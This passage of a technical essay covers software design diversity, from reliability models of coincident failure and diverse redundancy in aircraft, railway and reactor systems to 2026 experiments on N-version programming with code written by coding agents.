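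With this arrangement the mixture is worse only if θ exceeds 0.75 on the hard inputs. Mixing methods also helps a majority vote when θ is well below one half.

If just one method has a flat difficulty function, independence is restored, because a constant has zero covariance with anything. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues applied this result in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004) to a reactor protection system with two channels, only one of which contained software. Engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed on each of fewer than 20 types of demand (events that require the system to act), but they had only an average failure probability for the software.

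To get a conservative figure, Bishop and colleagues assume that all the software's failures occur on the types of demand where the other channel's hardware is weakest. Suppose the software fails on one demand in 10,000. The other channel's hardware fails on one demand in 1,000 for most types, but on one in 100 for a type that makes up 5% of demands. If the software's failures are all on that type, the software and the other channel fail together once in a million demands. If they failed independently across all demands, they would fail together about once in seven million. The calculation doesn't require the software's θ, but it does assume that the channels fail independently within each type of demand.

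Littlewood and colleagues extended the models to functional diversity, in which the two channels also measure different things, such as temperature and pressure in a reactor. They concluded that failures in such channels will probably still be positively correlated, because an event that is hard to handle from temperature readings may also be hard to handle from pressure readings.

### Random drawing and shared influences

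Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that no company draws a program at random from a population, and they offer two interpretations of the population. It may consist of real programmers, or of the programs that would result from repeating the same development many times. Salako justifies the second interpretation by pointing out that nobody can know in advance, or in practice even after delivery, exactly which faults a program contains. Under this interpretation, θ describes a manager's uncertainty before the work starts, which is the right quantity for deciding how to organise a project.

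The assumption about inputs suits protection systems, which have to respond to rare and widely separated events. Littlewood and colleagues treat the whole sequence of sensor readings during such an event as one input. For a flight controller, whose inputs change little from moment to moment, the formulas still give the long-run share of inputs on which versions fail together, but not how those failures cluster. A burst of failures may be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year.

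The assumption that versions are drawn independently is harder to defend. Salako lists three reasons to doubt it: teams may communicate indirectly, developers often share an education or reference books, and project managers send the same clarifications to everyone. He also argues that some apparent violations of the assumption are not violations. Shared education is plausibly one of these. If everyone the company could hire learned from the same textbook, the textbook's errors already contribute to θ, and two programmers are still independent draws from that population.

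An influence that varies from project to project and reaches every team within a project is different. Salako handles it by letting the difficulty function depend on the shared activities as well as on the input. Let s stand for what the teams in a project share, such as a particular answer from the coordinators, and let θ(x, s) be the probability that a version fails on x given s. Two versions then fail together with probability

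E[θ(X, S)²] = E[θ(X)²] + E[Var(θ given X)],

where θ(X) is the average of θ(X, S) over possible values of the shared influence, and the last term measures how much the influence changes θ on a typical input. The first term on the right is Eckhardt and Lee's result, and the second is additional dependence.

The second term can be large. In the worked example, suppose one project in ten sends out a misleading clarification, which causes 70% of versions to fail on the hard inputs. In the other nine, no version fails on them. The average version still fails on 7% of hard inputs, so its overall reliability is unchanged. But two versions now fail together on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.7², or 0.049, ten times as often as before.

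Voting among three versions now barely reduces the failure rate, from 0.0008 for one version to 0.00078. With a very large number of versions the rate rises to 0.001, because in one project in ten the majority is wrong on every hard input. The average θ on those inputs across all projects is only 0.07, far below one half, so a researcher who estimated θ by pooling programs from many projects would see no danger in adding versions.

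Salako also notes that some interaction between teams is desirable. If the coordinators correct a real error in the specification, the correction is a shared influence that improves both versions. He suggests that a cautious assessor should use Eckhardt and Lee's assumption of a single population, because there is no obvious way to measure how different two development processes are. That assumption is cautious about how much the methods differ but not about how isolated the teams are, since it leaves out the additional term for shared influences.

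### Averages and particular pairs

The models describe averages over all the programs a company might have produced, not the particular versions it has to rely on. For two finished programs, the formula keeps its form, but θA and θB become functions, each equal to 1 on inputs where its program fails and 0 elsewhere. Their covariance can have either sign. It is negative for two faulty versions that never fail on the same input, as it was for many pairs in 1986.

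Such pairs do not contradict the model. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to a coin that lands heads twice in two tosses, which does not show that the coin is biased. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, add that most pairs can have zero or negative correlation while the average joint failure rate is well above the square of the single-version rate, because a few strongly dependent pairs raise the average.

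A regulator usually wants to know how likely a particular system is to meet its target, which depends on the whole distribution of failure probabilities. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which diversity only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but reduces the 99th percentile from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if the better versions all shared a few faults, while the worse versions each had different additional faults. A second version would then do little for a typical project but protect well against an unusually bad program.

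To predict such distributions, Littlewood and colleagues had to add the assumption that each potential fault is present or absent independently of the others. Under this model, if an assessor believes that a single version fails on at most one input in 1,000, and that no particular fault has more than a 5% chance of being in a version, then the pair should fail together on at most one input in 20,000. This is because whichever fault makes the first version fail, the second has at most a 5% chance of containing it. Littlewood and colleagues admit that models of this kind are unrealistic in their details, and this one would not hold if a coordinator issued a misleading clarification, which would make the same fault likely in both versions.

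### Measurements of θ

Estimating θ directly requires many programs written to the same specification. In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004) analysed more than 6,000 such programs from the archive of the Valladolid online judge. They recorded the inputs on which each version failed and combined these records to approximate θ. The function was fairly flat for this relatively simple problem, and they concluded that voting or pairing would bring almost the full gain expected if versions failed independently.

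Bishop and Strigini later published the range of θ for about 3,000 of the first submissions. Each input caused between 10.1% and 22.8% of the programs to fail. The hardest input was 2.25 times as hard as the easiest, compared with 700 times in the worked example.

Bishop and Strigini use this ratio, k, to calculate the most dependence that any pattern of use could produce. For a given average p, the variance of θ is largest when only the easiest and hardest inputs occur. They show that a pair then fails together at most (k + 1)²/4k times as often as independence predicts, provided that p is not too large. For k = 2.25 this limit is 1.17, so a pair of these programs would fail together at most 17% more often than independent versions, however people used them. For k = 700 the limit is 175, and the factor in the worked example is 77.

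The measurement shows that the model's condition for independence can nearly hold in practice, which Eckhardt and Lee had thought unlikely. But it nearly held among programs that failed on at least a tenth of every kind of input, which makes them too unreliable for a safety system. By contrast, van der Meulen found a gain of about 100 for pairs of reliable programs, which means that when one version failed, the other failed on the same input about 1% of the time. For programs that fail once in 10,000 inputs, θ then has a standard deviation of about ten times its average. The remaining failures were concentrated on a small share of inputs, as in the worked example.

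An engineer with two or three versions of a new program cannot estimate θ in this way. Bishop and Strigini found no credible method for deriving θ for a specific safety application. As a starting point, they suggest that the ratio k could be estimated from the program logic before any failure is seen, if the chance of a fault grows with the amount of logic that an input exercises.

In a survey of programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers), most of them in the nuclear industry, the number of faults in 96 different control programs grew roughly in proportion to program size. This supports the assumption that difficulty rises with complexity for whole programs, but not yet for the individual inputs to which a difficulty function applies. Bishop and Strigini call it a first-cut assumption because developers may check complicated parts more carefully, in which case the function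 might not rise with complexity at all.

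## Diverse redundancy in aircraft, railways and reactors

Nobody can measure the difficulty function of a new flight controller or reactor protection system, so its engineers don't know how often two versions will fail together. They have used diversity anyway, though the best-known systems rarely take a majority vote among whole programs. How engineers combine the diverse parts depends mostly on what the system can safely do when those parts disagree.

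### Stopping on a disagreement

Knight and Leveson (1986) described how the Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg. If the programs gave different results, the signals turned red to stop the trains.

Any two-version system needs a safe state, such as red signals on a railway, because comparing two versions can reveal a disagreement but not which version is right. A system that must keep running must also choose which answer to use, for example by adding a third version and taking a vote.

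Assuming pessimistically that all faulty versions share the same fault, Bishop finds that a pair that stops on disagreement is safe 75% of the time if half of all versions are fault-free, and 99% of the time if nine in ten are. A voting triple is safe 50% and 97% of the time, respectively. However, the pair's stoppages carry their own risks, since staff may have to move trains by manual procedures until the system restarts.

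Two correct programs can disagree. When two trains approach the same junction, for example, the system can hold either one and let the other pass. If three programs vote on each signal separately, the result could mix parts of incompatible plans. Designers can prevent this by making the versions agree at each key decision, but Bishop notes that every agreement point constrains the designs and may make them less diverse. He considers railway interlocking, the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes, a good application for diverse programs because its inputs are simple on-or-off values and its requirements are well established.

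### Paired computers in the Airbus A320

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping, as a train can at a red signal. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers control all the main control surfaces electrically. Its designers had to prevent a faulty computer from moving a surface the wrong way, and all the computers from shutting down at once.

Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe five computers running simultaneously: two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Each has a command channel, which calculates the order for a control surface, and a monitor channel, which checks it. The two channels have separate processors, memory and power supplies. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for longer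 than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and the next one in a fixed priority order takes over. A single working computer can fly the aircraft safely. If all five fail, the pilots still have mechanical control of the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser.

Each computer therefore works like the Swedish pair and stops producing output when its two halves disagree. Another computer then takes over to keep the aircraft flying, without the system having to determine which half was right.

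The threshold has to be wide enough to allow for slight differences between the channels' sensors and clocks, or it would disconnect healthy computers. But a wider threshold lets more errors reach the control surfaces, so engineers have to check that the aircraft's handling and structure can tolerate any error too small to detect.

Airbus put different programs in the command and monitor channels so that they are less likely to compute the same wrong order, and in the ELAC and the SEC so that one fault is less likely to shut down all five computers. It therefore needed four software packages where one could have done the work. The two types of computer also have different functional specifications. Thomson-CSF built the ELAC around the 68010 microprocessor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SEC around the 80186.

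In their 2006 conference paper *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris add that the two channels inside a computer share basically the same hardware design. They also describe the SEC as simpler and therefore more robust. It leaves out the flight envelope protections, which stop the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

Fewer companies now make electronic components, so two design teams that choose parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the two teams agree in advance to use different components. This forced diversity requires the teams to communicate, which the original rules of N-version programming forbade.

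### One program on three processors

The Boeing 777, the company's first fly-by-wire airliner, has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes that use different processors. According to Ken Garlington's 1996 newsgroup post *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, all the lanes run the same source code, which Boeing's supplier compiled with three different compilers. Garlington, a Lockheed engineer, was recalling conference material, so this is second-hand evidence. He also wrote that, in his experience, diversity in code did not mean much.

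Littlewood and Strigini sort the ways of seeking diversity by the faults they guard against: mistakes in the overall structure or algorithms, coding mistakes, and defects in the underlying compilers, processors and operating system. Diversity at one level usually also helps against faults at the levels below it. Two teams that use different algorithms will also write different code, which is less likely to trigger the same compiler fault, but using different compilers does not protect against a wrong algorithm.

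The 777's lanes protect against faulty processors and compilers, but a mistake in the source code reaches every lane, so Boeing has to remove such mistakes by review and testing. The A320's diversity starts earlier in development, with separate specifications for its two types of computer, though a mistake in the requirements for the whole aircraft could still affect all four software packages.

Littlewood and Strigini report a general opinion that the most threatening mistakes are made early in development, and they broadly agree. They also say that nobody has statistical evidence for ranking these measures. An expensive experiment could show how well a measure worked for one system, but not whether it would work as well for the next. The same limit applies to the laboratory results on programming languages described earlier.

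### Reactors and functional diversity

A reactor protection system rarely has to act, and it has a safe action available, which is to shut the reactor down. Designers often use two channels and let either one trigger the shutdown. Because the decision is yes-or-no, the reactor shuts down whenever the channels disagree, and the system fails to act only when both channels fail. The drawback is that a false alarm from either channel also shuts the reactor down. If every ten years each channel causes one needless shutdown, the pair causes about two.

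In the Canadian CANDU reactors, Bishop reports, two diverse computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the design needs no voter between them.

If two channels read the same instruments and follow the same specification, a mistake in that specification can make both fail. If it sets the wrong pressure limit, both programs will apply that limit even if they are written correctly. Engineers can avoid this with functional diversity, in which the channels measure different physical quantities, such as pressure and temperature. The programs then have different inputs and calculations, and an error in one specification does not necessarily occur in the other.

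Bishop warns that relying too heavily on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", and suggests that designers may get more from system-level diversity. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that functional diversity would be the most effective measure if early mistakes are the main threat. However, the probability models suggest that failures in functionally diverse channels are still likely to be positively correlated.

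### What the operating record can show

These systems have a good service record. *Diversity*, a research overview by the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, says that after many years no safety-relevant failures due to software design faults had been reported in Airbus flight-control computers or several railway systems.

The Airbus fly-by-wire fleet's record is too short to establish the reliability that aircraft need. Traverse and colleagues reported that the fleet had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006. Even if all the aircraft had run the same software and none had suffered a catastrophic failure, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such failures is below about one in 13 million hours. The target of one in a billion hours is about 75 times stricter. The fleet actually included several aircraft types with different software, so the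 evidence for any one system is weaker still.

There is also no comparison group, because nobody has flown a fleet of A320s with a single software package, and the 777 differs from the A320 in too many other ways to serve as a control. Airbus and Boeing both develop flight-control software to the strictest standards, and that alone might account for the good record.

Traverse and colleagues describe two flights on which having two types of computer did help. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs overheated, because a batch of them contained a component whose temperature range did not match the specification. On an A340, an unusual failure in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. Both were common-mode hardware failures that left the computers of the other type unaffected. They are good evidence for using different hardware, but neither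 involved a software fault.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Operating experience would accumulate too slowly to solve the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight should be one in a billion. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. If 10,000 copies were tested together, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test with reasonable statistical error rates needs three failures, which would take those copies 342 years.

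Extrapolating from the faults found in debugging doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted trends to six programs whose failure rates had fallen as testers removed faults. They assumed that a program processes only one input a minute in service and that testers can run inputs a thousand times faster. Finding the last fault that must be removed to reach the target failure rate would still take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

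The independence assumption seems to offer a way around this. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, a rate testers can measure, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions, or roughly once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the chance of two or more failing together in a given hour could be anything from zero to about one in 200.

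The calculation is circular because it assumes that versions fail independently, which sets the rate at which they fail together without evidence. A voted system fails whenever two of its versions fail together, so a claim that the system's failure rate is one in a billion implies that each pair fails together less often than that. Testers cannot measure so low a rate for a pair any more easily than for the whole system.

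A long test with no joint failures doesn't show that versions fail independently either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate one joint failure in ten billion hours for each pair of versions and three in ten billion hours for the system, which is over 300 times too low.

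Experiments can refute the assumption that programs fail independently when the programs fail often enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm it for programs that almost never fail. Researchers can likewise check more refined formulas for joint failures only on much less reliable programs.

Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, show how much an estimate of joint failure depends on the formula used. In the 1986 data, pairs with one version from each university failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts and 1/64 as often as a single version. An engineer could apply either ratio to programs a hundred times as reliable. Using the ratio to independence gives a joint failure probability of about one in a billion, while using the ratio to a single version gives about one in ten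 million. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that justifies choosing either.

Butler and Finelli's argument concerns the limits of what engineers can demonstrate, and it applies equally to a single program. It doesn't imply that diverse programs are unreliable. They conclude that, at this level, engineers have to choose between diverse versions and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) by extrapolating or by reasoning without experiments.

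### How certifiers treat diversity

Aviation authorities do not ask for a failure probability for software. Briere and colleagues explain that the numerical analysis for Airbus covers physical faults, while engineers assess design faults qualitatively. Airbus aims to write the software as well as it can and treats dissimilarity as an additional precaution. Similarly, under DO-178C, the current guidance for airborne software, published in 2011, dissimilar versions normally come on top of the usual verification because the protection they provide can rarely be measured.

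Diversity can earn some credit elsewhere in the design. Traverse and colleagues say that the rules do not clearly require a system to tolerate design faults, unless the manufacturer wants to reduce its development assurance effort. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, ARP4754A, the 2010 guidelines for developing aircraft systems, lets a manufacturer develop two suitably independent parts to the second-highest level of rigour instead of one to the highest. This substitutes diversity for some of the process without quantifying either. For cars, Popov and colleagues note that the standard ISO 26262 highly recommends diverse design to detect errors at its most demanding safety level.

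The 1993 version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy on common-cause failure in digital systems required an applicant to analyse each accident considered in the plant's safety analysis on the assumption that a shared fault had disabled the digital protection system. If the fault would prevent a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function that would be adequate.

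The Commission's staff proposed a broader policy in 2022 (SECY-22-0076), and the Commission approved it with changes in May 2023. Applicants may now use risk analysis, and may rely on measures other than diversity if they justify them in proportion to the risk. They must still provide diversity where a shared failure poses a significant risk that other measures don't adequately address, and they still may not assume that redundant digital channels fail independently. The staff revised its review guidance in 2024 to match.

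Aircraft designers may soon have to consider voting again. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse's slides for a May 2026 meeting on dependable computing, lists possible roles for AI in the cockpit. Beside a "virtual co-pilot" that could take over from an incapacitated pilot, he wrote "Vote?"

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Popov and colleagues point out that the average failure rate is not always the right measure. The aviation rules expect no catastrophic failure in the operational life of all aircraft of one type, so the relevant measure is the chance that the system never fails. For a simple enough program, an assessor might reasonably believe that this chance is high because the program has no faults.

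Bev Littlewood and John Rushby built on this idea in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). They consider a system that fails only if both channels fail. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability a. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning it will never fail in service. The assessor gives a probability b that B is not perfect.

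If B is perfect, the system can't fail. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ a × b.

Multiplying is valid here, although it was not for two failure probabilities. If B fails on a particular input, that input is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But knowing only that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about which input has arrived, so if a is already known, the chance that A fails on the next demand stays the same.

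If channel A fails once in a thousand demands and channel B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in a million demands. About 3,000 failure-free tests can support the figure for A. The figure for B depends on the program's simplicity, on formal verification and on the record of similar programs. It is still a judgement, and an assessor may find it hard to defend, but this approach removes the need to measure how often the two channels fail together.

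In practice, the assessor doesn't know a or b exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If both channels rely on the same statement of the requirements and it is wrong, A may be much worse than expected and B may also be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability c for such a shared problem, and assuming that the system then always fails. The result becomes

c + (1 − c) × a × b,

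where a and b are now the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared problem. If c is one in 100,000, the figure in the example rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million. Almost all of the remaining risk then comes from what the channels share, so a better program for either channel would hardly reduce it.

Perfection is also a strict requirement, since a program with a fault too minor ever to matter would not meet it. In 2017 Xingyu Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the argument to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may fail but are very unlikely to do so in the lifetime of a whole fleet.

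The simple channel must not act unnecessarily. In a reactor, an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money, but on an aircraft, a monitor that wrongly switches off a working system could cause an accident. Designers of such a monitor therefore also need evidence about its false alarms, which the complex channel does not protect against.

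## Repeating the test with programs written by language models

N-version programming is still used in only a few critical systems, partly because each extra version costs about as much as the first. Coding agents have cut that cost. They are language models run inside a program, called a harness, that lets them write files, run code and correct errors. An engineer can now have dozens of agents each write a version from the same specification. In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus did this with the specification from the 1986 experiment and published the results in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

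### The launch program, forty years later

Ron and colleagues used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 worked examples, the function for comparing real numbers and a short instruction that suggested no method. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted.

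Forty-eight programs passed. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 produced one that crashed immediately, and 4 produced one that gave a wrong result. All 6 Cursor programs passed, but only 10 of OpenCode's 18 and 8 of Gemini's 15 did.

Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared all 241 results with those of a new reference program in Python, which they had checked with 82 tests. Twenty-seven versions agreed with the reference on every result, which is good evidence that the reference is right. The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs and the average version on 387, compared with an average of 702 in 1986.

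Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, suggests that the 1986 programs failed more often because students wrote them, and says that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates. In a mailing-list message, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) compared the reliance on students to psychology's reliance on American undergraduates. The later evidence is mixed, though, since NASA's twenty versions, written for a different problem, failed more often than the 1986 programs.

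Two or more of the agents' versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic is 29.2, far above the 2.576 that Ron and colleagues required to reject independence.

### The circle fault

Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is met when the list contains three radar points, a set number of places apart, that do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a second test of the same kind. A program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three.

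The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. If it has one, the smallest enclosing circle has the triangle's longest side as its diameter, the third point lies inside it, and the circle through all three points is larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they do not. If it is 4 or 14, the program gives the right answer. The fault therefore matters only when the given radius falls between the two radii and no other group of points determines whether the condition is met.

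Condition 2 applies the same test to consecutive points, but few versions failed on it. Masking may be the reason, since a long list contains many groups of consecutive points.

Ron and colleagues did not print a list of which versions failed on which inputs, but their counts are detailed enough to infer one. Suppose that 18 of the 48 versions contain the circle fault and that it makes all 18 fail on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of them have no other failures. The other two, including the worst version, also fail on inputs of their own. Two further versions fail together on ten inputs, and one version fails alone on about 435. This arrangement reproduces five published figures exactly:

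- 429 inputs on which two or more versions fail
- 115.36 such inputs expected under independence
- 121 pairs of versions that fail on identical inputs
- 11,844 three-version systems that never fail
- an average of 130.99 failures per three-version system

It remains an inference, though it is hard to see how a very different arrangement could match all five. Ron and colleagues have put their code and the generated programs online, so others can check it directly. Jones reports 424 to 426 inputs with coincident failures in each language, compared with 419 in the paper, and calculates higher expected numbers. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

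If the inference is right, the circle fault accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, or 98%, and explains why the excess over independence, a factor of 3.7, looks milder than the tenfold excess in 1986. Knight and Leveson's statistic counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or eighteen. In each language, two or more versions failed on the same 419 inputs, while independence predicts 24 such inputs for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Pooling the languages raises the expected number to 115 but the observed number only to 429. The pooled result is milder mostly because the versions in all three languages fail on the same inputs, although Ron and colleagues attribute it to a more varied population.

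The average pair of versions is a better basis for comparison with 1986. By the same inference, an average pair of versions written by agents fails together on 57 inputs in a million, about 550 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 36 times in 1986.

### A hard requirement or an ambiguous one

Ron and colleagues write in their abstract that many of the coincident failures can be traced to places where the specification is particularly hard or ambiguous, and in their conclusion they blame "specification weaknesses". The circle requirement may be hard, but it is not ambiguous. The 1986 document requires programs to test whether three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. No reading of that wording requires the circle to pass through all three points, and Ron and colleagues call the shortcut incorrect. A clearer document would help only if it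 warned programmers about this mistake, but N-version specifications are supposed to leave out such hints about method.

They did find one real ambiguity. Conditions 3 and 10 concern the angle at a point between two others, which a programmer can measure as, say, 10 degrees or 350. The 1986 glossary allows both because the condition comes out the same in exact arithmetic. However, the supplied comparison function uses only six significant digits, so it distinguishes small angles more finely than large ones, and the two methods can disagree on borderline inputs. The reference program measured the angle one way and some versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview measured it the other way. Ron and colleagues counted the differences as failures.

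Those versions did what the glossary permits, so it is debatable whether they failed at all. The ambiguity can also explain very little of the dependence. The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, yet two or more of them failed together on 419 inputs. The angle and all other causes can therefore account for at most ten of the 429 coincident failures.

Ron and colleagues propose using shared faults to detect and repair ambiguous specifications. Doing so would have removed about 2% of the coincident failures in this test. The rest came from a mistake in geometry, like the one that caused the missing 180-degree case in 1986.

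### Different harnesses, models and languages

The circle fault appeared across every division that Ron and colleagues set up between versions, except one. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same harness, 55% of pairs from different harnesses, and 55% of pairs written in different languages.

The published counts imply that the fault appears in eight of the 17 Rust versions, five of the 13 Pascal versions and five of the 18 Python versions. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Jones also sees no significant difference between the languages. He thinks most programming mistakes have little to do with the language. The circle fault fits that view, since a programmer would make it before choosing any syntax.

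None of the 11 admitted versions from Codex failed on any input. All 18 faulty versions came from the other four harnesses, where they make up 49% of the admitted programs. Codex ran only OpenAI's models, so the data do not show whether the harness or the models explain the difference. The acceptance test would not have revealed this difference in advance, because a program with the circle fault has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

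Models from different companies may make the same mistake because they learned from much the same text. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a confounder. The launch problem is also old and public, so several companies' training data could have included a faulty solution to it, or to the circle problem alone. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, made a similar point about another paper that June, comparing the models to people taught in much the same way. He hoped for more research before anyone claims that the technique is adequate for safety applications.

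### Why the vote kept the shared fault

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 three-version systems from the 48 programs and took a majority vote on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per system, and 68% of the systems never failed. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. The gain from voting is smaller than in 1986, even though the individual programs are better.

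| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average version | 702 | 387 |
| Average pair, both failing | 13.0 | 57 |
| Average three-version system | 36.7 | 131 |
| Reduction from voting among three | 19-fold | 3-fold |
| Average three-version system, if independent | 1.09 | 0.31 |

Most of the threefold gain comes from outvoting one bad program. The worst version accounts for 56% of all failures, and two correct versions mask each of its failures. Without that version, the average single program fails on 173 inputs and the average triple on 123, so voting reduces failures by less than a third.

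The published percentiles fit this account. The worst single version fails on 10,469 inputs, while for three-version systems both the 95th percentile and the maximum are 419 failures. A triple in which at least two members have the circle fault fails on exactly those 419 inputs, and 5,406 of the triples (31%) are of this kind. Voting thus eliminated the outlier's own failures, but it lowered the risk of a faulty result on those 419 inputs only from 37.5%, the share of single versions with the circle fault, to 31%.

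The probability that most of the voting versions have the fault falls slowly as versions are added. The next table gives this probability, first for versions drawn from these 48 programs, then for versions drawn from a much larger collection in which 37.5% have the fault.

| Versions voting | Majority faulty, drawn from the 48 | Majority faulty, large collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
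| 3 | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| 11 | 16.5% | 19.4% |

A vote among eleven versions would still be wrong on these inputs about one time in five, and getting the error rate below 1% would take more than 80 versions. The difficulty function is about 0.375 on these inputs, and the closer it is to one half, the more slowly a majority vote converges on the right answer. Without Codex, the difficulty function is almost one half. A majority of three versions drawn from the other four harnesses fails 48% of the time, compared with 49% for a single version.

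If the system has a safe state, an engineer can reduce wrong outputs by requiring all three versions to agree. All three have the circle fault in only 816 of the triples, so a system that stops on any disagreement would give a wrong output on about 20 inputs per million, averaged over all triples. It would stop on about 990 more.

Comparing versions could also let developers find and remove the fault before the system enters service. A version with the circle fault disagrees with a correct one about once in 2,400 random inputs, so 10,000 random inputs would have a 98% chance of exposing the difference. Someone would still have to work out which version was right, but only once. On this evidence, cheap extra versions are more useful in testing than in a vote, at least when not all of them have the fault.

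The experiment covers one short problem, with only one program for each combination of harness, model and language. It therefore cannot show how much repeated attempts by the same model differ, which matters to anyone who plans to vote among them.

### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model answered five times for each combination of problem, language and prompt, producing about 200,000 programs in total.

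The researchers started with 1,651 problems and dropped those that nearly all earlier generated programs had solved, those that most had failed, and those whose human solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The researchers then discarded any program that failed any of three basic tests, as a project would reject a version that failed acceptance testing. This removed 41% of the programs. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

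To measure dependence, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that two programs both failed, subtracted the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests, and divided the difference by the standard deviation. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three, their score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7, or 3. The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts.

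On edge cases the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to 72%. Part of the rise in the score comes from the larger number of tests, because the score grows with the square root of that number. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests but about 4.4 on 21. Relative to these maximums, the average rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so edge cases do make programs fail together more, but the increase is smaller than in the raw scores.

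Voting improved reliability modestly, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the proportion of cases in which a program or voting group passes every test for its problem. The 0.88 for single programs is hard to reconcile with the published percentages, which show that only 68% of the screened programs passed every test, so the comparisons between kinds of group are safer to use than the absolute values.

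For those comparisons they calculated what fraction of the possible gain a vote achieved. The possible gain is the improvement a vote among the same programs would bring if their failures fell on tests at random. For example, three programs that each fail one test in 30 are all unreliable by this definition. If their failures were random, a vote would pass all 30 tests 91% of the time. If all three fail the same test, the vote gains nothing.

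| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, three versions | Share of possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most. A vote among five programs from one model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and in three-way votes all twelve models did better when combined with other models than with more of their own programs. Mixing languages helped somewhat. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A developer who gives one model five differently worded prompts for the same problem should therefore expect the vote to be little better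 than with five identical prompts.

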